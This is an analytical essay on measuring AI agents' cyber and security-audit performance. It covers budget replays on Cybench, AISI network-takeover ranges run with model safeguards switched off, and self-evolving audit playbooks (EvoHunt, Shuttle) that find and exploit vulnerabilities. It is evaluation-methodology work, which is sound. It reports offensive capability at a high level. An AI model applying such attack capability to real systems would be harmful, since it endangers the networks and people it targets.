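*Beyond Success Rate* measures how the dollar budget per run affects Cybench scores. Most models could spend up to $2.10 per run. The paper then rescores the completed runs from their logs, counting a run as failed if it spent more than $0.80 before succeeding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 55.6% under the lower cap and 74.4% without it, a gain of 18.8 points (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1). DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, gains 10.3 points (4.3 to 17.1). GPT-5.5 gains only 2.6 points (0 to 6.0), because it solved 91.5% of the challenges for less than $0.80 each.

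In a replay, the scores at $0.80 and $2.10 come from the same transcripts. Everything up to the first $0.80 of spending is identical, so the whole difference between the scores comes from later successes. Two separate runs with those budgets could also differ for other reasons. The agent may find the right idea early in one run and miss it in the next, or the provider may have changed something in between.

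The same paper has an example of how noisy separate runs can be. DeepSeek v4 Flash ran on a set of defensive tasks once with a $2.10 limit and once with a $4.20 limit. It scored 0.9 points higher with the larger budget, with an interval from 4.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. A replay can't show a larger budget scoring lower, because removing late successes can only lower a score.

The method only works if the agents don't know their budget, and here they didn't. An agent that knew it had $0.80 might skip the slow checks and submit a guess, and its transcript would then differ from the start. A replay also can't show what would have happened above the original limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro's run was capped at $0.75, so a later cut at $0.80 could not have removed anything. Its gain of exactly zero, with an interval of zero width, is therefore not evidence that its score had plateaued.

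Self-evolution rules out pairing of this kind, because an agent with a rewritten prompt produces new transcripts. The seed agent's score can still come from a replay. An evaluator who has logged a set of long runs by the unchanged seed agent can use those logs to find its score at whatever budget the evolved agent used.

Experiments need to control for refusals as well as compute. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench because it refused the task in 106 of 117 runs. It solved the other 11, so a larger budget would not have raised its score. After the testers' account passed a verification check at OpenAI in July 2026, the same model scored 87.2%. *Beyond Success Rate* does not attribute the rise to the check alone, since the date and the provider's systems may have changed too, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period. Still, a self-evolution experiment that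 ran before and after such a change could report a gain of almost 80 points even if the agent had learned nothing.

### Ten runs at one network

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of a small company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms.

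According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per run. A newer checkpoint (a later version of the model's weights) completed it in 6 of 10 runs in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a harder network, with stronger security and no planted route in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none.

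With so few runs, the percentages need intervals. The usual plus-or-minus formula breaks down here (for 12 successes out of 12 it gives a margin of zero), so the table uses Wilson's. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

| Model | Range | Runs completed by the agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
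| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Three successes in ten runs are good evidence that a model can complete the whole attack more than very rarely, but little evidence of how often it will succeed. The rise from three successes to six does not establish that the success rate doubled, because two equally capable checkpoints would split nine successes among 20 runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. An evaluator would need around 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. Completions alone don't clearly separate the April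 checkpoint from Opus 4.6 either, though the average number of steps helps, at 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6.

The same arithmetic would apply to an agent that rewrote its scaffold and went from three successes to six on this range. Evaluators would also need to show that the underlying model had stayed the same, since the name "Claude Mythos Preview" referred to two different sets of weights within about a month.

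The April average also gives an idea of how much runs of one model differ on the same network with the same maximum budget. The ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three completed runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore stopped after about 18 steps on average, not far from where Opus 4.6 usually ended up.

On Zero Energy, the runs differed in speed instead. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* and Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) both base their headlines on the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. If AISI had applied the 50-million-token cap from its CTF tasks, the model's score would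 have fallen from 100% to 50% or less.

The intervals reflect only chance variation between runs on one network. Zero Energy was easier than intended because a routing mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials, and nobody was responding to the intrusion. These conditions applied to every run, so more runs would not have exposed them.

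### What an agent learns during a run and then loses

An agent has a lot of time to adapt within a 15-hour run. Help Net Security, citing AISI's technical paper, reports that the agents on Zero Energy formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

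Some of what the agent does within a run looks just like self-evolution. It writes a tool, finds that it fails and fixes it. During compaction, the model also does something close to keeping notes, because it decides which findings and dead ends to keep in the summary it will work from. But the agent loses its notes and tools when the run ends. Repeated successes from a fresh start are therefore evidence of reliability, whereas an agent that still had its notes from the first run might need only some of the same skill to succeed again.

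The length of each attempt therefore matters when judging a self-evolution loop. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Suppose a self-evolving agent makes ten attempts of 5 million tokens each, passes its notes from each attempt to the next, and succeeds on the tenth. Ten independent attempts of that length would probably all fail, so the notes would seem to have taken the agent past a plateau, when they may only have made up for the short attempts. The unmodified agent might also have succeeded in one uninterrupted attempt of 50 million tokens. Such an attempt is a fairer control than ten short ones for any claim that self-evolution takes an agent past a plateau.

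On The Last Ones, AISI found in April that Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, the newer checkpoint levels off before the cap, at an average that is high but short of the full 32 steps. The average flattens as more runs finish the task, because those runs can't gain any more steps, so the plateau doesn't show whether the model could have gone further on a longer task.

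### The limits that developers publish

Outsiders can make these comparisons only if they know the test settings, which are often unreported. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, including papers, leaderboards and the system cards in which developers describe a new model's tests. Of these, 69% omitted the token budget, 56% omitted the number of attempts the model had at each task, and 46% omitted the number of answers it could submit.

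Most of the developers' entries concern coding, mathematics or medicine. For TerminalBench, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives five attempts per task with one submission each, under the benchmark's own time limits, but no token budget. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives none of these details. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex used a scaffold called Simple Codex and also stated no limits. The cyber entries all come from AISI and its partners. The recent ones state 5 to 10 attempts and up to 50 million tokens for CTF tasks, while AISI's 2024 reports on OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet list no limits.

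Some results are nearly impossible to interpret without the number of attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rises from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra, and that Astra solves 20 of 22 challenges in a separate suite at least once. A score of about 20 of 22 could come from an agent that nearly always succeeds and gets one attempt at each challenge, or from an agent that succeeds on only 20% of attempts and gets ten at each.

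## EvoHunt and Shuttle: audit methods learned on old bugs and tested on new code

EvoHunt and Shuttle are two 2026 systems for security audits, in which an agent reads a program's source code and reports the weaknesses it finds. Both save what a self-evolution loop has learned and then test it on held-out targets. Both produced gains on new code, but EvoHunt's most quoted result is one of its weakest.

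### How EvoHunt writes a playbook

*Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, June 2026) introduced EvoHunt. EvoHunt's playbook is a set of text files with audit instructions on what to inspect first, which kinds of flaw to look for, and what evidence to collect before reporting one. The playbook starts empty. As its text changes, the model and the rest of the scaffold stay the same.

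Three agents take turns. The auditor uses the current playbook to audit a copy of a program and submits its findings. The checker compares them with the known answer, which the auditor never sees, and writes a report on what went wrong. The editor uses that report to revise the playbook. The researchers wrote the standing instructions for all three agents by hand.

EvoHunt stores every version in Git. It tests each revision against the best version so far on the next batch, which has up to ten new cases and a few similar old ones, and the winner becomes the base for the next revision. Because most of the batch is new, a revision can't win just by fixing the failures that prompted it. But the batches are so small that luck probably decided many of these comparisons. On the later test, even the best auditor found its target only about one time in nine, so a batch of 12 might contain a single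 success.

Wang's team ran the loop once with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software and once with GLM-5.1, an open model, in OpenCode. Each run produced 82 candidate revisions and 38 accepted updates. The finished playbooks were 1,616 and 2,177 lines long, and the two runs together cost about $1,400.

The cases came from GitHub's database of security advisories, which are public notices of known vulnerabilities. The researchers kept only serious bugs that they could reproduce on their own machines. The loop learned from 813 advisories published from 2023 to 2025. The researchers then froze the playbooks and tested them on 371 advisories from January to April 2026. To score, the auditor had to report the bug in the advisory and identify the same faulty component and cause. Any other bug counted as a miss, even if it was real.

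### 42 cases against 34

Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* takes its headline from one comparison. GLM-5.1 with its playbook found 42 of the test bugs (11.3%), while Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial scanner, found 34 (9.2%).

The paper's case-by-case results show that the two systems found mostly different bugs. Both found seven, only GLM-5.1 found another 35, and only Codex Security found another 27. If the systems were equally good and chance decided which one found each of the 62 unshared bugs, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference in detection rates runs from roughly 2 percentage points in favour of Codex Security to 6 in favour of GLM-5.1.

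Even a clear win over Codex Security would be weak evidence about the playbook's effect, because GLM-5.1 had already matched it with an empty playbook, finding 36 bugs. The two systems also differ in software and workflow, and Codex Security submitted 1,601 findings for judging, compared with 645 from GLM-5.1.

### The same model with and without its playbook

Comparing the same model with and without a playbook is a cleaner test, and the case-by-case results allow it for four models. The two Qwen models are smaller and used playbooks that the stronger models had developed. The last column gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the playbook made no difference.

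| Model | Playbook from | Found without | Found with | Only without | Only with | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 6 | 23 | 2 | 19 | 0.02% |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 36 | 42 | 20 | 26 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4 | 9 | 19 | 7 | 17 | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.1 | 9 | 24 | 7 | 22 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 55% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-5.1 | 4 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 0.2% |

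The improvement for GPT-5.4 is hard to attribute to chance. GLM-5.1 gained 26 bugs and lost 20, for a net gain of six. Wang and colleagues suggest that a playbook can cause an agent to miss some bugs by directing its search elsewhere. With only one result per case for each agent, however, this effect can't be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs. Running the agent twice with an empty playbook would show how many results change without any help. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) similarly reports a net gain on simulated banking tasks, with 23 newly correct results and 10 newly wrong ones.

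GLM-5.1 did get better at proving the bugs it found. It produced working exploits for 31 target bugs, up from 18, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Some of GLM-5.1's extra matches may come from reporting more findings. An audit counts as a success if any of its findings matches the advisory, so a longer list works a little like extra attempts. With the playbook, GLM-5.1 submitted 44% more findings and matched 17% more bugs. Its playbook contains eight instructions to go on auditing all other kinds of vulnerability. A useful control would be an agent with an empty playbook and a single instruction to keep looking until it had used the same number of tokens. GPT-5.4 submitted 39% more findings, but its matches nearly quadrupled, so the extra findings can't explain most of its gain.

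The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge all the findings, including its own. They checked its verdicts for consistency but did not reread every transcript. Two people also independently judged whether each finding was real in a sample of serious findings that matched no advisory. In that sample, 5 of GPT-5.4's 17 findings were false alarms without the playbook, compared with none of 25 with it. GLM-5.1's false-alarm rate stayed at about 45% either way. The human check therefore supports the claim that GPT-5.4's playbook made it more careful, without relying on GPT-5.4 to grade itself.

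### Passing the playbook to weaker models

Both Qwen models found several times as many bugs with the GLM playbook as without a playbook, while the GPT playbook helped less. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each playbook leaves to the model's judgment. The GPT playbook has the auditor follow three to six parts of the program and drop the less promising ones. The GLM playbook lists the checks one by one and contains some version of "enumerate ALL" or "continue auditing" more than thirty times, which may be the kind of explicit instruction a weak model needs.

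The software could also be responsible. GLM-5.1 and both Qwen models ran in OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, so the GLM playbook was already adapted to the program the Qwen models used. Each Qwen model also received an adapter, a short file of extra guidance that the loop had revised on old cases to suit that model. The gains in the table come from the playbook and adapter together.

Still, the GLM playbook probably did more than fix a mismatch between one model and its scaffold. Such a fix should do little for a different model, but two other models could evidently use something in the playbook. Wei and colleagues' workflow search, by contrast, seems mostly to have fixed that kind of mismatch.

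It is less clear that they needed these particular lessons, since any long, sensible checklist might help a weak auditor. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2026), a study outside security, controlled for this with a placebo playbook of the same length that contained only generic advice. EvoHunt has no such control, nor a comparison with a playbook written by an expert. Ziyue Wang, one of its creators, told Help Net Security that a comparison with an expert's playbook is hard to arrange because many of the best expert workflows are proprietary.

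### Why a saved playbook is better evidence

EvoHunt's playbooks were final before the auditor opened the first test case, so they could not contain notes from failed attempts at the test bugs, as rewritten prompts can. *MetaVul* (2026), a later system for detecting vulnerabilities, follows the same order, searching for better scaffolds on one set of data and then testing them on held-out data with both the original model and others.

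A saved playbook also lets other people check the claim in ways that a single successful transcript doesn't. They can search the playbook for the names of test projects, run it again, delete a section to see what happens, or give it to another model.

The revision histories suggest that the loop learned some of the test's scoring criteria. Early revisions of the GPT playbook added checks based on CVSS, the severity scale the judge used to decide which findings qualified. Late revisions of the GLM playbook added root-cause matching, which the judge required for credit. The share of GPT-5.4's findings that qualified rose from 10.7% to 27.1% with its playbook. These additions are legitimate, since human auditors also need to grade severity and identify causes, but part of the improvement might disappear under a different scoring system.

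Previously unreported bugs avoid this problem, because the software's maintainers decide whether they are real. Maintainers had confirmed 28 of EvoHunt's discoveries across 18 projects when the paper appeared, and another six by the time of the press report. One was a flaw that had been in a database library since 2016. This is good evidence that the agents can find unknown bugs, but it doesn't show what the playbook contributed, because no agent without one searched the same projects. Wang put the total number of findings in the thousands, so the confirmed bugs are a small part of the output.

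### What a split by date leaves open

EvoHunt splits advisories by publication date, which keeps test advisories out of the playbook but not necessarily out of the model's training data. That data ended in August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and in April 2025 for the Qwen models, well before the first test case. For GLM-5.1 it ended in January 2026, which overlaps with the first month of the test. If GLM-5.1's training data included some of that month's advisories, the model would have had an advantage with or without the playbook. That would not by itself explain the rise from 36 to 42, but it could help explain why GLM-5.1 matched Codex Security with an empty playbook.

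An earlier cutoff doesn't remove every trace of a bug either. The faulty code exists before anyone reports it (for almost ten years in the database library), and a public fix can come before the advisory. A model's training data may therefore include the code and even the fix, but not the advisory.

Old and new bugs can also resemble each other. Of the 201 code repositories in the test, 51 also appeared in the learning set. Developers who made a mistake in one part of a project may have repeated it elsewhere, so a lesson from the first bug could lead an auditor to the second. This overlap is realistic for a company that audits its own code every few months, but it makes the results weaker evidence about unfamiliar code. The main results combine repeated and new repositories, and a separate score for the 150 new ones would be more informative.

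Each loop produced 82 candidate playbooks but selected among them using old cases, so the selection could not inflate the test score. Testing several finished playbooks on the 371 test cases and publishing only the best result would inflate it. Wang and colleagues report a single evolution run per model, which they call an existence proof. The percentages in the table therefore apply to these particular playbooks, and a second run of the same loop might produce a much better or worse one.

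Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, observe that papers typically report gains from evolved prompts and playbooks on a single benchmark. EvoHunt's results on test advisories also come from a single benchmark, built from one source of advisories, and EvoHunt's creators acknowledge that the playbooks may have adapted to patterns in that source.

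### Crediting single edits in Shuttle

EvoHunt accepts or rejects each revision as a whole. Nearly all accepted revisions changed both the workflow and the knowledge about vulnerabilities, so you can't tell from the score which change helped. *Shuttle* (Xue, She and colleagues, 2026) tries to credit each edit separately.

LucidScan is a workflow for auditing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Its first version, generation 0, had three steps: divide the code into parts, propose possible threats, and reason through each one. Over eight rounds, Shuttle turned it into a much larger workflow, generation 8. The model that scanned the code stayed the same.

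Each step records what it read and wrote, and each suspected bug keeps the same ID throughout the workflow. Shuttle runs every version three times on ten training projects. If at least two of the three runs find a known bug, Shuttle uses the bug's ID to trace it back to the step that first proposed it and protects that step from harmful edits. Otherwise, Shuttle looks for where the workflow missed the bug. For example, two related functions may have ended up in different parts, or a later step may have dismissed a correct suspicion.

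A model then proposes edits based on a summary of these failures. The edits are meant to revise "how to audit, never what bug to find", so the model doesn't see the projects' names, their code or the known bugs. A separate reviewer rejects any edit that includes details of a particular case.

After running the workflow with a batch of edits, Shuttle does the accounting:

1. A bug found through steps that only one edit changed counts in that edit's favour.
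2. A bug found through steps that several edits changed counts for none of them.
3. A bug that the old version found and the new one missed counts against every edit that changed a step on its old path.
4. Shuttle removes edits whose total is zero or negative, and those that damage reliable detections.

If two edits changed the same step, this method can't separate their effects, so Shuttle reruns the affected part of the workflow with one edit removed and compares the results.

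### A gain of six that hid a loss of 14

The training projects contain 79 known bugs of medium severity or worse, so three runs can score at most 237 hits. Generation 2 scored 116. Shuttle then added three edits at once, and the score rose to 122.

The total suggests a small success. But the ledger credited 18 hits to a new step for planning questions and two to a step for deriving conditions, and charged 14 to a rewrite of the threat-modelling step:

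116 + 18 + 2 − 14 = 122

The ledger predicts 136 hits without the rewrite. Xue and colleagues removed the rewrite, ran the workflow three more times on all ten projects, and got exactly 136. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have kept an edit that apparently lost more than twice as many hits as the net gain. An analyst agent that had ordinary logs but no ledger recommended dropping all three edits, including the one that added 18 hits.

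The ledger records which steps a hit passed through, but it doesn't show whether those steps caused the hit. The workflow might have found the same bug by another route without the new step. The re-run tests this by removing the edit and measuring what happens.

Re-runs also vary by chance, and Shuttle's records allow a rough estimate of this variation. In one evaluation of generation 6, the workflow found 38 bugs in all three runs and 11 in two. It had 147 hits in total, so it must have found another 11 bugs once. Each of the 22 bugs found in only one or two runs adds about 1 to the variance of the total. The standard deviation is then √22, or about 4.7 hits, and about 6.6 for the difference between two evaluations. The paper gives two totals for generation 6, 147 and 153, which differ by about that much.

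If generation 2 was about as variable, the first gain of six could be noise. The rise from 122 to 136 is about twice the standard deviation, which is decent evidence that the rewrite did harm, but its exact match with the prediction was partly luck. The two hits credited to the condition-deriving step are too few to show that it helped.

Round seven fits the ledger less well. Four edits raised the score from 147 to 154. The ledger credited one edit with six hits, another with one, and the other two with none. Shuttle removed the two with none because they had made three previously reliable detections less reliable. Based on the ledger, the score should have stayed at 154, but the re-run scored 173. The discarded edits may have interfered with other steps in a way the ledger didn't capture, or the re-run may have scored unusually high by chance. Repeating it several times would help distinguish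 between these explanations.

None of this casts doubt on the overall improvement, since the score rose from 64 hits to 182 over eight rounds. It is harder to say how much of that rise depended on the ledger. Xue and colleagues also tried three simpler versions of Shuttle without the ledger, and all three got worse within four rounds. But those versions kept every batch of edits, even when the score fell. EvoHunt's simpler rule, which keeps the old version unless the new one does better, might have prevented much of the decline.

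### Thirteen other projects and a live contest

Shuttle's main test used 13 projects from repositories that had played no part in the eight rounds. The researchers chose each generation using only training results. On the test projects, the average share of serious bugs found per project rose from 28.6% for generation 0 to 70.3% for generation 8. Results improved on 11 projects and stayed the same on two.

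Generation 0 averaged 28.7% on the training projects, almost the same as on the new ones, and generation 8 reached 82.1% on the training projects. Roughly four fifths of the training gain therefore carried over to new projects. An earlier pilot had no reviewer to reject case-specific edits. It reached 88.5% on its own development projects but averaged 63.9% on four others, and its token use per project grew almost 27-fold.

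Three of those four pilot projects are among the 13 test projects, so the researchers had seen how an earlier system failed on them before they designed this one. That doesn't seem to have helped much, since Generation 8 still did poorly on two of the three, and leaving out all three would make the average gain slightly larger.

Extra compute could explain part of the improvement, because generation 8 searches for threats in four parallel branches and surely uses more tokens than the original three steps. Running generation 0 three times closed only some of the gap, finding 36.8% of the bugs in total, although the same number of tokens might allow more than three runs. As with EvoHunt, there was only one full evolution run.

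The researchers also entered the evolved workflow in a live audit contest that ended in November 2026 and drew findings from 896 people. The workflow found 34 of the 72 bugs that the organisers rated high or medium, including six of the eight rated high, and finished third overall. Nobody had an answer key when the audit began, so the contest is a stronger test of how the workflow performs on new code than old projects with known bugs are.

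Before submission, LucidScan's findings went through a filter for the contest's rules, a check for duplicates, and a test that each bug could be demonstrated. The paper doesn't specify how much of this people did and how much was automated. The organisers accepted 78 of the 84 findings submitted. This 93% acceptance rate measures LucidScan and the filters together, since the filters had already removed an unknown number of bad reports. They may also have removed some good ones, in which case LucidScan itself found more than 34 of the serious bugs. Generation 0 did not enter the contest, so we can't tell how many of those bugs the original three steps would have found with the same filters.

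## Whether an optimised scaffold solves new tasks or old ones more often

GPT-5.4 found nearly four times as many bugs with EvoHunt's playbook as without it. But each case was run only once, so the results don't show whether the playbook let the model find bugs it couldn't find before, or made it more likely to find bugs it would already have found in some runs.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, distinguish these possibilities by running agents up to 128 times on each task. They call a gain "elicitation" if the agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve, and "expansion" if it can solve new ones. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the target could get much of the benefit of elicitation by trying more often, whereas expansion would let them compromise targets that they could not by retrying. The paper's experiments, like most studies of this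 question, are outside security.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls

Like the longer fine-tuning of Qwen2.5, a new scaffold can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. For example, an optimised scaffold might make the agent start each of ten tasks with the same routine. The routine could suit four of the tasks very well but, on two others, keep the agent from trying an unusual approach that occasionally worked before.

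| Tasks | Success rate per attempt, seed scaffold | Success rate per attempt, optimised scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Four that suit the routine | 50% | 90% |
| Two that need an unusual approach | 5% | 0% |
| Two that the routine doesn't affect | 5% | 5% |
| Two that are too hard either way | 0% | 0% |
| **pass@1** | **22.0%** | **37.0%** |
| **pass@64** | **78.5%** | **59.2%** |

A task that an agent solves 5% of the time adds little to pass@1, but the agent has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The optimised scaffold no longer solves two such tasks, but it succeeds more often on four others that the seed agent would have solved within 64 attempts anyway.

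Even pass@64 doesn't reliably separate tasks an agent can't solve from tasks it rarely solves. An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts at a task will fail all 64 more than half the time. When a task counts as newly solved, the agent may therefore have raised its success rate from 1% to 3% rather than gained a new ability.

### Frequent successes and rare ones

Kim's team optimised scaffolds with Meta-Harness, a system in which a coding model reads earlier scaffolds, their scores and transcripts, then writes new ones. Claude Opus 5 wrote up to 40 candidates per run, and the team used separate validation tasks to pick the winner. The model that solved the tasks stayed the same throughout. For comparison, the researchers ran the seed scaffold with a larger model or with more reasoning effort.

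Three of the test sets are classification tasks: diagnosing illnesses from symptoms (212 cases), naming the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench, 100 cases) and identifying the starting materials of a chemical reaction (USPTO, 100 cases). The small model here was GPT-OSS-20B, and the large one was GPT-OSS-120B.

| Test set | pass@1: small model, seed | pass@1: small model, optimised | pass@1: large model, seed | pass@64: small model, seed | pass@64: small model, optimised | pass@64: large model, seed |
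|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the optimised small model beats the large one by 16 points when each gets one attempt, but the lead is gone by the eleventh attempt. The seed scaffold solved 53 cases at least once. The optimised scaffold solved 49 of those, missed the other four and solved seven new ones. The 49 shared cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1, so most of the gain comes from solving cases more often that the seed scaffold could already solve. If the two scaffolds had equal coverage, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur by chance about 55% of the time.

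Some of the coverage may come from variety in the prompts. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their replies. The seed scaffold drew new random examples for each prompt, while the optimised one retrieved relevant examples from a memory that it rebuilt for each repetition. When the researchers froze that memory, pass@64 fell by two or three points on all three sets. A scaffold that always picks the most relevant examples may do better on average but give the model fewer chances to find an unlikely solution.

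The other two test sets require the agent to gather information as it works. They consist of 300 HotpotQA questions that each require several documents, and 168 AppWorld tasks in simulated phone and office applications. Each task got 128 attempts. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The seed scaffold repeated the original question as its second search query and never retrieved the article about the producer in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold searched for the producer by name, retrieved the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. For practical purposes this is expansion, because retries alone would have been very unlikely to produce the same answer.

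### What happened on the hard tasks

Overall scores did not show the optimised scaffolds' weakness on the hardest questions. Of 41 hard questions in HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B solved 29 within 128 attempts with the seed scaffold and 29 or 30 with the optimised ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 32 with the seed scaffold. One optimised scaffold with looser limits on model calls and searches scored below the seed at pass@128 on hard questions, although it was ahead at pass@1.

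Kim and colleagues then repeated the optimisation with more weight on hard questions. The change raised pass@1 on those questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the number solved within 128 attempts stayed at 30. They also tested all 40 candidates from one run, and none matched the larger model on hard questions at any number of attempts.

These differences amount to only two or three questions. The AppWorld results are more favourable. Of its 63 hard tasks, the agent solved 52 with the seed scaffold and between 56 and 58 with the optimised ones. Higher reasoning effort with the seed scaffold also reached 58. The paper stresses that optimisation never beat the stronger alternative on hard tasks, but on AppWorld it extended what the original agent could solve.

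The classification scaffold transferred badly to new domains. The researchers gave it labelled examples from three of them (financial reports, emotions in short texts and banking queries) without optimising it further. At pass@64 it scored below the seed scaffold on all three, by 6, 8 and 11 points. It had small leads on the first two at pass@1, but lost both by the second attempt.

At least one cause is visible in the code. The scaffold chose a prompt according to the number and length of the labels. One prompt allowed several labels per answer, which suits legal cases with several charges. The scaffold also chose that prompt for banking queries, where only one label is correct, so the model sometimes gave the right label with a wrong one and got no credit.

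### Spending the same attempts on retries

Kim's curves leave out the attempts that went into producing the optimised scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count them in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and gave every method five attempts per task. They didn't count the work of editing the scaffold, and this omission slightly favours evolution.

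In one version of the experiment, the agent never learned whether it had passed, and it had to choose one final answer. In the other, it could use the benchmark's tests after each attempt, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The scores are averages over the three models.

| Use of the five attempts | Without tests: final answer correct | With tests: solved at least once |
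|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Retrying with a summary of the last attempt | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one scaffold across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

One attempt with the seed scaffold scored about 68%. Without tests, the shared evolved scaffold scored no higher, and GPT-5.4's score fell by more than five points. With tests, the best method kept the scaffold fixed and carried forward a summary of the last failure.

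That winning method also adapts to each target, much like the prompt rewriting that Wei and colleagues tried with Qwen2.5. Their prompt rewriting nearly tied with plain repetition, whereas this method beats repetition by five points, or four to five tasks, possibly because newer models learn more from a failed attempt. The result therefore shows only that rewriting the scaffold added nothing to a good summary, not that adaptation is useless. With ten attempts and Opus 4.6, however, rewriting the scaffold for each task scored slightly higher, at 94.4% against 93.1%, a difference of about one task.

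The paper also lists a pass@1 of 82.0% for plain repetition and 69.7% for the shared evolved scaffold. These figures aren't comparable, because the repetition score counts the best of five attempts, already selected using the tests. A better baseline is the seed's single-attempt score of 67.6%, which the evolved scaffold beat by only two points on tasks it had practised on.

The optimised scaffold did no better on new tasks, on average, than the original. The researchers evolved it on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another ten, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after optimisation. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the budget for Opus 4.6 didn't help either.

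Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting. Their logs contain edits that would help with only one task, such as the exact version of a program to install or the columns of a particular dataset, but these examples come from the scaffolds rewritten for each task, where such edits are expected. The shared scaffold mostly gained general rules, such as producing a first version of the output early. It had also improved so little on its training tasks that there was little improvement to lose on others.

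The test was also too small to rule out a modest gain. Three models each made two attempts at 34 tasks, for a total of 204 attempts per scaffold. If those attempts were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would extend about nine percentage points either way. Using the same tasks for both scaffolds narrows the interval, but the experiment could still have missed a gain of five points.

The result was the opposite in games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules by playing, Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools. The score also depends on efficiency, but the agent completed more levels too, 6.2 per game instead of 4.5. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra with only a notes file misread the symbols and was still stuck on the second level after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools,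 it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

These changes happened while the agent was playing the game it was scored on, so they are in-episode adaptation. They show that a scaffold can get a model past an obstacle, but not that the tools would help in another game.

### Writing useful notes and using them

A self-evolution loop can also fail because the model writes poor updates or can't use good ones. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by having one model write the updates and another solve the tasks. They tried seven models as writers and six as solvers on software repair, tool use and a mixed set of tasks called SkillsBench.

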